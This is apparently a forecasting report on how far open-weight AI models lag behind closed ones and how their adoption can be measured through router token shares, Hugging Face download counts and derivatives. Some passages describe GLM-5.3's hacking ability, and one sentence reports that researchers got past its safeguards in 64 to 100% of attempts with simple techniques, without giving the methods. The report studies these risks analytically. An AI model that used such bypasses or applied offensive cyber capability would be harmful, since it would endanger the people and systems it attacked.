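Z.ai then showed that a follower can close much of this gap without training a new base model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain in its model card to post-training, the further training that follows the long and costly first stage. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 about two months earlier. Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Distillation may also have contributed, because the agencies also accuse Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

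### Deciding whether to publish

The capability lag ends when anyone publishes a good enough model, so one company holding back has little effect if another is close behind.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with the material solved 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%. But Constantin also reports Moonshot's result for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which solved 85.7%, so anyone who wanted a model better at cyberattacks than K3.1 Pro could use DeepSeek's instead.

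Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 mattered more as a precedent than for its effect on the lag. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delayed release on safety grounds. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model. The effect on the lag was small, since Moonshot took 11 and 12 days over the same step with K3 and K3.1 Pro. The extra testing also did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100% of attempts using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

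Alibaba went further and kept its flagship closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that customers can use the model only through Alibaba's services. This was partly a return to earlier practice, since Alibaba had not released open weights for any Max model until Qwen3.8-Max three months before, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). For Qwen4, Alibaba has promised weights only for smaller models. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed probably changed the lag very little, because the model came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 48.5%, against 67.2% for Kimi K3.1, whose weights were already public.

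Other companies have changed their position on open models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of them in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after seeing DeepSeek-R1 succeed.

A government could stop several developers from releasing open models at once, which would affect the lag far more than one company's choice. China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption covers models that people can already download, but a developer might need a licence before uploading a new flagship. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable,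 and a quick licence would add only days to the lag. But Chinese companies publish nearly all the strongest open models, so if the ministry refused licences for the best of them, no other developer could immediately replace them.

### Closed models that the public never sees

Every lag in the previous section starts when a closed model becomes public. The developer had the capability earlier, so

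lag from first attainment = time held back + lag from public release

Developers can hold a model back for a long time before releasing it to the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in important software. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks unaided, on 28 August. The lag is 80 days if counted from Fable 5's release and more than four months if counted from the April announcement. The true lag is longer still, because Anthropic had the model for some time before announcing it.

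The gap between companies' internal and public models may be growing. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

If companies keep their most capable models private, the lag measured from public release will shrink or even turn negative, since an open model could reach some level before any public closed model does. Open developers might have slowed down, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, but a forecaster looking only at public releases might conclude that they had sped up. These companies can also use their private models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet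 decisive, and expected it to become decisive within a few years.

### Whether money decides

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that open laboratories have plenty of talent and enough compute to keep up with closed models on established benchmarks, and he admits surprise that the closed companies' larger budgets haven't produced a growing lead. He doubts that open developers can keep funding this work. Many people want open models, but the supply depends on whether releasing the weights fits a business strategy that brings in revenue, which attracts investment for the next model. Closed companies have a further advantage because they can see what real tasks look like from the daily use of their coding agents, and could feed this directly into training.

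Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight labs would run into funding difficulties first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. He doesn't expect changes in access to distillation to decide the outcome.

The US agencies' view is the most serious challenge to this. If copying is the core of these companies' development, they can follow the frontier on a small budget as long as they can query the latest American models, and losing that access would hurt them however much money they had. Epoch AI's estimate gives this view some support, since losing a threefold saving would roughly double the lag. But a company that had to replace those savings would need to buy more compute, and whether it could would depend on its finances. Lambert himself expects governments and other institutions to find new ways to fund open models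 so that they don't depend on a few private companies, and these backers might accept losses that ordinary investors would not.

By early December 2026, the slowdown he predicted had not appeared among the leading open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for K3. Alibaba's return to closed flagship models fits his argument about business strategy, but even if funding trouble began in December, it might not affect models until well into 2027.

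### Slow causes and sudden ones

Compute, staff and published methods change slowly enough for a forecaster to anticipate their effects. Data centres take years to build, and even doubling the compute shortage adds only two months to the lag at the 60-fold rate. Forecasters get less notice of changes in funding, three to nine months if Lambert is right. American companies could act within days by blocking suspicious accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly altering their answers. But followers would keep the data they had already collected, so the effect would appear only in later models.

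Post-training is harder to anticipate, and GLM-5.3's gains in hacking surprised even Z.ai. Anyone extrapolating from GLM-5.2 in June would have been badly wrong by the end of August.

Release decisions can disrupt a trend in the lag within a week. A company that has published its models' weights can announce that it will keep those of its next flagship private, a ministry can withhold a licence, and a closed developer can unexpectedly publish weights.

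## What routing data show about the use of open models

The adoption lag starts when a developer publishes a model's weights. Routers give the quickest evidence of adoption because they record each request as it passes through. On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of all tokens rose from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters in the year to November 2026. It is much less clear how far that change extends beyond OpenRouter's customers.

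### How a router counts use

OpenRouter lets developers use models from many providers through one account, instead of opening an account with each provider and writing separate code for it. The developer names a model in the request, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider that runs it. Switching models can be as simple as changing that name. Several providers often offer the same open model, so OpenRouter, which draws on more than 80 providers, picks one using live measurements of each, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026).

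For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the provider, the response delay and the number of tokens in and out. It also logs whether the user cancelled and whether the model called a tool, such as a search engine. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the main study of these records, used only this metadata, not the text of prompts or responses.

The open share is a simple fraction:

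open share = tokens processed by open-weight models / tokens processed by all models

Both totals include the prompt, the model's answer and any hidden reasoning. By late 2025, the average request had over 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 output tokens, so prompts made up about 94% of the total.

According to OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, the token counts come from each provider's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same document can yield different totals on different models. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* leave out requests that customers keep private, and list a model's free version separately from its paid one.

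### A hundred trillion tokens

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Open-weight models reached about a third of weekly tokens by the end of that period. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% and other open models 13.7%. The Chinese share was as low as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 and close to 30% in some weeks of 2025.

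Open use jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed up after the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign of real production use. They also concluded that the market had reached an equilibrium with open models at roughly 30%, but within a year that figure was wrong by a factor of more than two.

The data on tasks come from a much smaller sample. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google text classifier, using only customers who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. Roleplay and storytelling made up about 52% of open-model tokens, and programming 15 to 20%. For Anthropic's models, more than 80% of tokens went to programming and technology. Open models therefore did far less than a third of the difficult work in 2025, even though they accounted for a third of all tokens.

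The sample probably leans towards customers who care about price, since they had the most reason to accept the discount. The classifier also read only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt (around 250 tokens), while coding prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens. These problems could shift the percentages somewhat but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between open models and Anthropic's.

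The leading open models changed quickly. At the start of the period, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together accounted for more than half of all open-model tokens. By late 2025, no open model had more than about 25% of those tokens, and five to seven models shared most of the traffic. DeepSeek was still the largest open developer over the full period, with 14.37 trillion tokens compared with 5.59 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen.

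Aubakirova and colleagues also tracked cohorts of customers who started using a model in the same month, counting how many were active in later months. Most cohorts shrank fast. The exceptions were mainly early users of closed models. About 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve some problem the customers had, and that the customers then built their systems around them.

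No DeepSeek cohort was as stable. Some DeepSeek users came back after leaving, including those who started with R1 in April 2025, whose activity rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and found them worse. A price cut or a new application built on R1 could produce the same rise, and metadata can't show which explanation is right. Metadata also can't show whether a customer who disappears has stopped using the model or signed a contract directly with a host, which a company with a large, steady workload has good reason to do.

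With turnover this high, a curve for R1 alone would show interest fading while the use of equally capable open models was still growing.

### From a third to nearly three-quarters

SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a summary of the two companies' announcement, reports that open models accounted for 71.7% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 26.8% a year earlier. The 26.8% figure is a little below the one-third share that Aubakirova and colleagues found for late 2025, perhaps because the share varies from week to week.

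Total traffic grew even faster. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November 2026, against 7.18 trillion in a similar week of 2025. Combining these totals with the two shares gives a rough split:

| | November 2025, per week | November 2026, per week | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 1.9 trillion | 151 trillion | 78-fold |
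| Closed models | 5.3 trillion | 59 trillion | 11-fold |

Closed models' share of traffic fell even though their traffic grew elevenfold. Most of the open-model traffic was new rather than moved over from closed models, and some of it may be work that nobody would have paid closed-model prices for.

Open models also cost about a quarter as much per token as closed models on average, by SnipVote's figures. If that ratio holds for the tokens people bought, open models' 71.7% share of tokens corresponds to about 39% of spending. Yicai Global likewise notes that Chinese developers lead in traffic but struggle to turn it into revenue, because foreign models remain highly competitive for valuable tasks.

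Open-weight models also processed most of the tokens on a second router, the AI Gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel, though a smaller share than on the first. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that their share was 56% in August 2026. The two routers' figures are three months apart, so growth in the use of open models may explain part of the difference.

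Anyone extending the OpenRouter series beyond November 2026 will also have to account for a break in it. On 16 November, Hugging Face began sending its customers' language-model requests, which are for open-weight models, through OpenRouter instead of its own router. If OpenRouter includes these requests in its totals, the open share will rise even if no one changes which models they use.

### MiMo-V2-Flash and the top ten

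Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released an open model called MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. By January 2026 the model accounted for 27.2% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand (2026) counted in *The ATOM Report*, a rise too fast for a survey or annual report to capture.

The percentage needs careful reading, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most-used open models of each month. MiMo's 27.2% is a share of those ten models' tokens, so its share of all traffic was

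27.2% × (top-ten open tokens / all open tokens) × (all open tokens / all tokens)

If open models still had about a third of OpenRouter's traffic in January, MiMo had at most 9% of the total. Its share was lower if many people were using open models outside the top ten. For example, if the top ten covered 73.5% of open-model tokens, MiMo's share of all open-model tokens would have been 20%, not 27.2%.

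The cutoff most affects models near the bottom of the list. In the same data, Meta's share falls from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Meta model made the top ten, though people may well have kept using several of them. A developer with many moderately popular models can likewise drop out of the series while a developer with one very popular model remains. MiMo's starting share of zero is accurate, since the model did not exist before December.

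Price also helped MiMo. An undated copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* ranks the free version of MiMo-V2-Flash second with 416 billion tokens, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 552 billion. So at least a large part of the surge came from people who paid nothing. The surge is weak evidence that developers preferred MiMo to other open models at equal prices, but good evidence of how quickly they will switch models.

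MiMo's lead did not last. MiniMax M2.5 was first in another OpenRouter ranking from early 2026, with 2.09 trillion tokens. In the week to 6 September, the only Xiaomi model in the top ten was a successor, MiMo-V2.5, in tenth place.

### Why token share can mislead

OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models, so they probably switch sooner than a bank or hospital that has spent months testing one model. About 83% of tokens in the 2025 study were in English and only 5% in simplified Chinese, which suggests that OpenRouter's data include little of the use of Chinese models within China.

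Open models likely account for a larger share of use on routers than of all AI use. People who want Claude or GPT can go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, or use their apps, and none of that traffic reaches a router. Customers for open models also buy directly from hosts, but they have more reason to use a router, since it compares hosts for them.

Free offers can raise or lower the open share. In the week to 6 September 2026, free versions of two open models, MiniMax M3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, together processed 8.7 trillion tokens, 11% of the top ten's total. In late 2025 xAI, a closed developer, gave its models away through some consumer apps, which would have lowered the open share. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one of their charts for this reason.

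A few large customers may account for much of the traffic. OpenRouter has advertised more than 300 trillion tokens a month and more than 10 million users, or about a million tokens (750,000 words) per user per day. Few people could type or read anywhere near that much, so most of the tokens must come from software running automatically. In the November week, a single version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed 65 trillion tokens, 31% of everything on OpenRouter. If this version is open-weight, as V4.1-Flash is, leaving it out would cut open models' share from 72% to about 59%. The token totals don't show whether thousands of companies or only a few used it.

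Agents, which work through a task in many steps, inflate the count further. At each step an agent typically sends the model the whole history of the task again. If every step adds a tokens to the history, n steps use

a × n(n + 1) / 2

prompt tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens per step, a 50-step task comes to 2.55 million tokens, although it contains only 100,000 tokens of distinct material. A task of 100 steps comes to 10.1 million, almost four times as many. Part of the growth in open-model tokens in 2026 may therefore reflect longer agent tasks.

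### Small models that routers never see

Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models, defined as those under 15 billion parameters, were losing share to larger ones. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post by Mozilla.ai, objects that small models are the ones people run on laptops and ordinary graphics cards, using free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp. OpenRouter has no record of such use. Small models' share on OpenRouter would fall whether people had stopped using them or had moved them onto their own machines.

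The criticism is right, and Aubakirova and colleagues concede in their study that total use of small models may have grown. But Mozilla.ai has no figures for local use either. It calls wide deployment "highly probable" and recommends its own tracking tool, which would cover only people who choose to install it.

For dangerous capabilities, the gap in routing data matters most when a small model becomes able to do what only a very large one could do before. While the capability requires a rack of expensive hardware, hosts have the advantage over people running the model themselves. Once a model that fits on a desktop computer has the same capability, its use can grow without passing through any router.

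### One host compared with the router

OpenRouter is also small compared with the largest hosts. Its ten most-used models processed about 10.8 trillion tokens a day in the week to 6 September 2026, roughly a quarter of the 40 trillion a day that Fireworks had passed in August. Cloutier and colleagues point out that Fireworks' August volume was twice that of OpenAI's API at the end of March, but the comparison favors Fireworks because five months of rapid growth separate the two figures.

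By November, OpenRouter had grown to 30 trillion tokens a day, about 21.5 trillion of them from open models. Fireworks again announced more than 40 trillion, but Lambert (2026) explains in *How big is the open model economy today?* that the new figure covers only models that customers had customised. This part of the business had more than doubled since the summer, and he expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion a day. If he is right, one host handles more than four times as many tokens as all the open models on OpenRouter.

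Adding the totals together could count some tokens twice, because routers send their requests to hosts. Fireworks also chose which figures to announce. Lambert considers every available measure of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", and he could find no figures from Amazon or Microsoft that separate open models from closed ones on their cloud services. Even so, the totals differ enough to show that most hosted use of open models happens outside OpenRouter. Customised models are especially easy to miss, because public rankings don't include a company's private version of an open model.

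### Dating the first wave of use

Routing data are most useful for timing. They can show within days that developers have started using a new model. Because OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually easily, that date marks an early point in the model's wider adoption. The data also show relative demand among hosted models at current prices, as long as the forecaster separates free versions from paid ones.

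GLM-5.3 shows how quickly people can adopt an open model with serious hacking ability. In the week ending 6 September, nine days after Z.ai published the weights, the model processed 3.02 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, 128% more than the week before. If the threshold for adoption is a trillion routed tokens a week, the lag was at most nine days.

It may even have been zero. The growth rate implies about 1.3 trillion tokens in the previous week, which began four days before the weights came out, so some of those tokens may have gone to Z.ai's own servers while the model was still closed. OpenRouter records which provider handled each request, so a forecaster with access to those records could start counting from the first request sent to an independent host.

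These token counts do not measure uncontrolled deployment, and they are not a dependable proxy for private use, because routed and private use can move in opposite directions. Cheap hosting can increase routed use while giving people less reason to buy their own hardware. If hosts began blocking requests for cyberattacks and some attackers moved to private machines, the routing data would show only a fall in demand.

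## What download counts show about adoption

Anyone who wants to run a model on a private machine first needs a copy of its weights, which usually comes from Hugging Face. The site's public download counts track this step, which routing data miss. But they count requests to a server, and a single request may come from a company with thousands of customers or from a program checking for updates.

### What adds one to the count

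A large model's weights are often split across dozens of files. Counting every file would count one download dozens of times, so Hugging Face counts requests for a marker file. The default marker is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every web request for the marker adds one to the download count. That includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without transferring it, so a program can raise the count just by checking whether its stored copy is current.

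Software libraries can choose other markers for counting downloads. Every file in the GGUF format, which people use to run models on ordinary computers, counts separately, so copying a folder of ten GGUF versions adds ten downloads. Fetching the weights without requesting the marker adds no downloads. Software Mansion's code library includes a function, *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()*, that raises the count when an app fetches the company's models.

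Hugging Face removes more repetition from its download counts for datasets than for models. Its *Datasets Download Stats* explains that all files fetched by one IP address within five minutes count as a single download. The published rule for models does not include this grouping.

A company could download a model once, copy it to 50 servers and offer it to 20,000 customers. A software team with no customers could run automated tests that download the same model 1,000 times a day. After a month, the company would have added one download to the model's count and the team would have added 30,000.

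Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that vLLM, a program for running models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its testing, although hardly anyone uses that model. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that Composer, the model inside the Cursor code editor, is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese open model, but Cursor's users don't add to the original model's download count.

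Even the totals can change afterwards. Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reported all-time counts that fell from one day to the next, which a true running total can't do. One person replied that the falls should be read as corrections. Hugging Face may be removing spam, which yjernite lists as one of several complications in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a note from Hugging Face's group for research data. Others include cached copies, VPNs and rented machines whose internet addresses keep changing.

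### The growth of 1,500 language models

Lambert and Brand try to find a usable trend in these counts by excluding most models. They track about 1,500 prominent models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text. They leave out image generators and embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines) because these can dominate download totals but have little to do with advances in AI.

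The trend combines two series. Hugging Face supplied monthly history for leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Lambert and Brand filtered this series for abnormal days, using a threshold of 2.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the daily counts. In its usual form, the rule treats a day as abnormally high if

downloads that day > Q₃ + 2.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

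where a quarter of days fall below Q₁ and a quarter above Q₃. If the middle half of days ranged from 1,000 to 3,000 downloads, the limit would be 8,000. From July 2025 Lambert and Brand collected totals themselves every day, and from August they added each month's unfiltered increase to the filtered history.

By March 2026 the models had 2.04 billion total downloads, six times the 339 million of a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from the change of method, since the June 2025 data would have excluded a burst of automated requests that the September data would have included. The method also changed around the time Chinese models overtook American ones, in late July 2025. Their lead then grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million. The change of method could have moved the date of the overtaking by some weeks or exaggerated the lead, but it is unlikely to have created the shift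 towards Chinese models, because they also gained a larger share of OpenRouter's tokens and of new adaptations.

Most of these downloads are of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75%, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone account for 33.8%. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

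Lambert and Brand find that, for countries and big model families, downloads correlate strongly with the other evidence of use. But downloads can badly misrepresent how much a single large model is used. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash briefly took more than a quarter of the open-model tokens in their OpenRouter data, but nothing comparable appeared in the download counts.

### Five years of complete logs

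Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The logs let them count at most one download per user per day, which outsiders cannot do. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site. Those models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, or about 2.2 billion.

Removing duplicate downloads doesn't remove those made by a test that runs once a day. Old models still had implausibly high counts, so for many results Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This limit suits a forecast about new capabilities, but excludes real use by people who keep a model for years, as someone running one privately might.

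They measured concentration with two standard tools from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each developer's share of downloads. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same index, which is about 2.6 here. Because the shares are squared, the HHI depends mostly on the largest developers. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete inequality, also reflects how little the smallest developers have.

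Downloads were most concentrated before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of them. Concentration fell sharply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which thousands of hobbyists adapted. Longpre and colleagues think DeepSeek and Qwen may now be reversing the trend.

Downloads remain very unequal across individual models. The 2,875 models that ever reached the weekly top 200 account for 49.6% of downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to just 200 models, apparently misreading this result. Someone could still track about half of all downloads by following fewer than 3,000 models.

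### Comparing a model with others of its size

A raw count says little about how well a new model is doing. Models with 1.5 billion parameters routinely get 10 to 50 times as many downloads as models with 400 billion, partly because automated tests load them more often. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m,t) = D(m,t) / C₁₀(b,t)

Here m is the model, t is the number of days since its release, and D(m,t) is its total downloads by that day. The model's size class, one of seven, is b, and C₁₀(b,t) is the tenth-highest download total that leading models in that class had reached at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than that tenth-place total. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place over the average because one extremely popular small model can raise the average about tenfold.

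Qwen3.5-4B, a model from February 2026, belongs to the class with 1 to 5 billion parameters:

| Days after release | Cutoff for the class | Downloads of Qwen3.5-4B | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24,000 | 166,000 | 6.97 |
| 30 | 500,000 | 2.4 million | 4.80 |
| 60 | 1.5 million | 6.3 million | 4.09 |

At 30 days, for example, 2.4 million downloads divided by a cutoff of 500,000 gives a score of 4.8. Total downloads grew 38-fold between day 7 and day 60, but the score fell because the cutoff grew more than 60-fold.

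The cutoffs also give a rough adoption lag for a successful model. If adoption means a million downloads and the cutoff rises steadily between days 30 and 60, the tenth-ranked small model gets there around day 45. For the largest models, dividing published downloads by published scores gives a cutoff of about 730,000 at day 60 and 1.09 million at day 90, so it reaches a million around day 82. These lags apply only to successful models. According to the spring report, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release.

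Size matters less at the start. In the first week, the cutoff is about 61,000 downloads for models above 250 billion parameters and 24,000 for models of 1 to 5 billion. The small models overtake the large ones later, perhaps because developers build them into software that downloads them repeatedly.

RAM doesn't fully correct for overall market growth. The lists of leading models include some from 2024, when people and programs made far fewer requests, so a newer model can exceed an older one's early total without being more popular for its time.

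### GPT-OSS 120B and MiniMax M2.1

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and MiniMax M2.1 are both in the class of models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, and both easily beat its cutoff in their first week. GPT-OSS 120B stayed far above it, but MiniMax M2.1 fell below it within two months.

| Days after release | GPT-OSS 120B downloads | RAM | MiniMax M2.1 downloads | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 429,000 | 19.19 | 93,000 | 4.16 |
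| 14 | 788,000 | 10.18 | 195,000 | 2.52 |
| 30 | 2.7 million | 13.09 | 246,000 | 1.19 |
| 60 | 6.5 million | 13.68 | 323,000 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 10.3 million | 21.68 | 372,000 | 0.78 |
| 180 | 21.5 million | 20.31 | Not yet reached | |

In its third month, GPT-OSS 120B was gaining nearly 890,000 downloads a week, twice as many as in its first. MiniMax M2.1 had slowed from 93,000 in its first week to about 11,000 a week. The slight recovery in its score between days 60 and 90 is probably an artefact, because any new downloads raise the score when the cutoff stays the same. The table implies a cutoff of about 475,000 on both days, and Lambert and Brand carry the old cutoff forward whenever the new one would be lower.

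The high scores of GPT-OSS 120B are also partly due to weak competition. It had 37.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, while the next most downloaded model in its class had 6.1 million. DeepSeek OCR, a small model that reads text from images, had almost exactly as many downloads after 180 days as GPT-OSS 120B (21.4 million), but it scored only 2.30 in its more crowded class.

Customers may have moved to MiniMax's newer model, M2.5, which led an OpenRouter ranking in early 2026.

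DeepSeek V3.2 shows the risk of relying on any single reading. It scored between 0.41 and 0.59 during its first 90 days and had 648,000 downloads by the end of that period. Yet in Lambert and Brand's list of the most-downloaded models, it had 16 million by 23 May, before it was 180 days old. A 25-fold rise in under three months looks more like the result of an automated process or a change in counting than of new users, though the public data aren't enough to confirm this.

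GLM-5.3, the open model with strong hacking ability, had a good but unexceptional launch by this measure. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists 410,100 downloads for it and a seven-day score of 3.39, counting from a release on 4 September, but the weights appeared on 28 August. The score is too high if it compares two weeks of GLM-5.3's downloads with one week of its rivals'. Lambert and Brand's spring figures imply that the cutoff for the largest models rises by about 84% in the second week, which would lower the score to about 1.8.

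### The 1% above 100 billion parameters

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's broader analysis of its site, published in August 2026. Of 2.96 million public model repositories (the folders that hold models), 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022. Models under 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1%. These last two percentages cover only models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same analysis.

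The total includes every kind of model, and old embedding models dominate it, so the low percentage for large models doesn't prove that people ignore frontier-level open models. One embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 85 every second. That is three-quarters as many as Lambert and Brand counted for all the language models they tracked over more than two years. Nearly all of these requests must come from software, and they lower the percentage for large models regardless of how much those models are used.

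One per cent of such a large total is still a lot of downloads. Together, the ten most-downloaded models in each of Lambert and Brand's two largest size classes had 197 million downloads by May 2026. The spring report also uses RAM data to compare leading models directly, and finds that those with 1 to 9 billion parameters get only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion.

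A download of a large model can also represent far more use than a download of a small one. Most people use a model as big as Kimi K3 through a host, which needs only a few copies to serve all its customers. On OpenRouter, where open models handle most of the traffic, the leading open models are mostly large.

The low share fits the view that few people run frontier-level models at home, but it doesn't confirm it. A hosting company and a private group that each downloaded one copy would look the same in the counts.

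Likes, which users give a model by clicking a button on its page, have the opposite bias, favouring new and famous models. Only one model appears in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads. Likes rise within days of a major release, so they are good for detecting attention, but people can like a model without having the hardware to run it or intending to do so.

### Adapted versions as a second signal

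A derivative is a model made from a released one, for instance by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or compressing it. Fine-tuning requires loading the weights and running them on suitable hardware, so a published fine-tune is much better evidence of use than a download.

Lambert and Brand count derivatives using the base_model tag, where uploaders can name the parent model. They include only derivatives that have more than five downloads and a parent among their 1,500 models, and they exclude copies that merely repackage a model for local use. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Qwen passed Llama as the leading base for derivatives in mid-2024, more than a year before it passed Llama in total downloads. The exact month Qwen took the lead in derivatives is uncertain, because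 Lambert and Brand attribute most of an unusual spike in June 2024 to spam that got through their filter.

The totals depend on what counts as a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave a total of 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day. At that rate the March figure would have grown by at most 29,000 by the end of July, but the summer figure is 38,000 higher, so the two reports probably used different rules or dates. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report.

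Software also makes a growing share of these uploads. In September 2026, programs identifying themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. A script that compresses one model in twenty ways can produce twenty derivatives without any new users.

Derivatives also matter for download counts, because many people download models from someone other than the developer. In Longpre and colleagues' data, lmstudio-community, which specialises in repackaging other developers' models, had 16.4% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. That was the largest share of any publisher, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Qwen with 4.6%. Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models that were on Hugging Face in summer 2026.

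Someone tracking GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's own page could therefore miss much of its spread among private users. To account for this, Longpre and colleagues credit each derivative's downloads to the original model in some of their results. A forecaster tracking a dangerous capability has to check the derivatives first, since fine-tuning may have weakened the capability or removed the safeguards around it.

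### Copies that Hugging Face never counts

Lambert and Brand's totals exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese model library that distributes many of the same models. Since Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models and many of their users are in China, the totals probably miss a good deal of use. Adding ModelScope's figures to Hugging Face's would fix this only if both sites counted requests the same way.

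Cloud companies often store their own copies of open models, so a customer who starts one there may send no request to Hugging Face. A business can also keep copies on its internal network. Companies that fine-tune an open model for their own products usually have no reason to publish the result, and unpublished models don't appear in the derivative counts either.

For a threshold such as 10,000 private machines, these gaps make downloads a poor substitute for counting the machines themselves.

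## Where open models run: hardware, local copies and exposed servers

Nobody keeps a register of the private machines that run open models. Forecasters can estimate roughly when private use of a model becomes possible by working out which machines have enough memory to run it. They can also count the machines running open models that owners have left open to the internet, but these account for only a small and unusual part of private use.

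### How much memory a model needs

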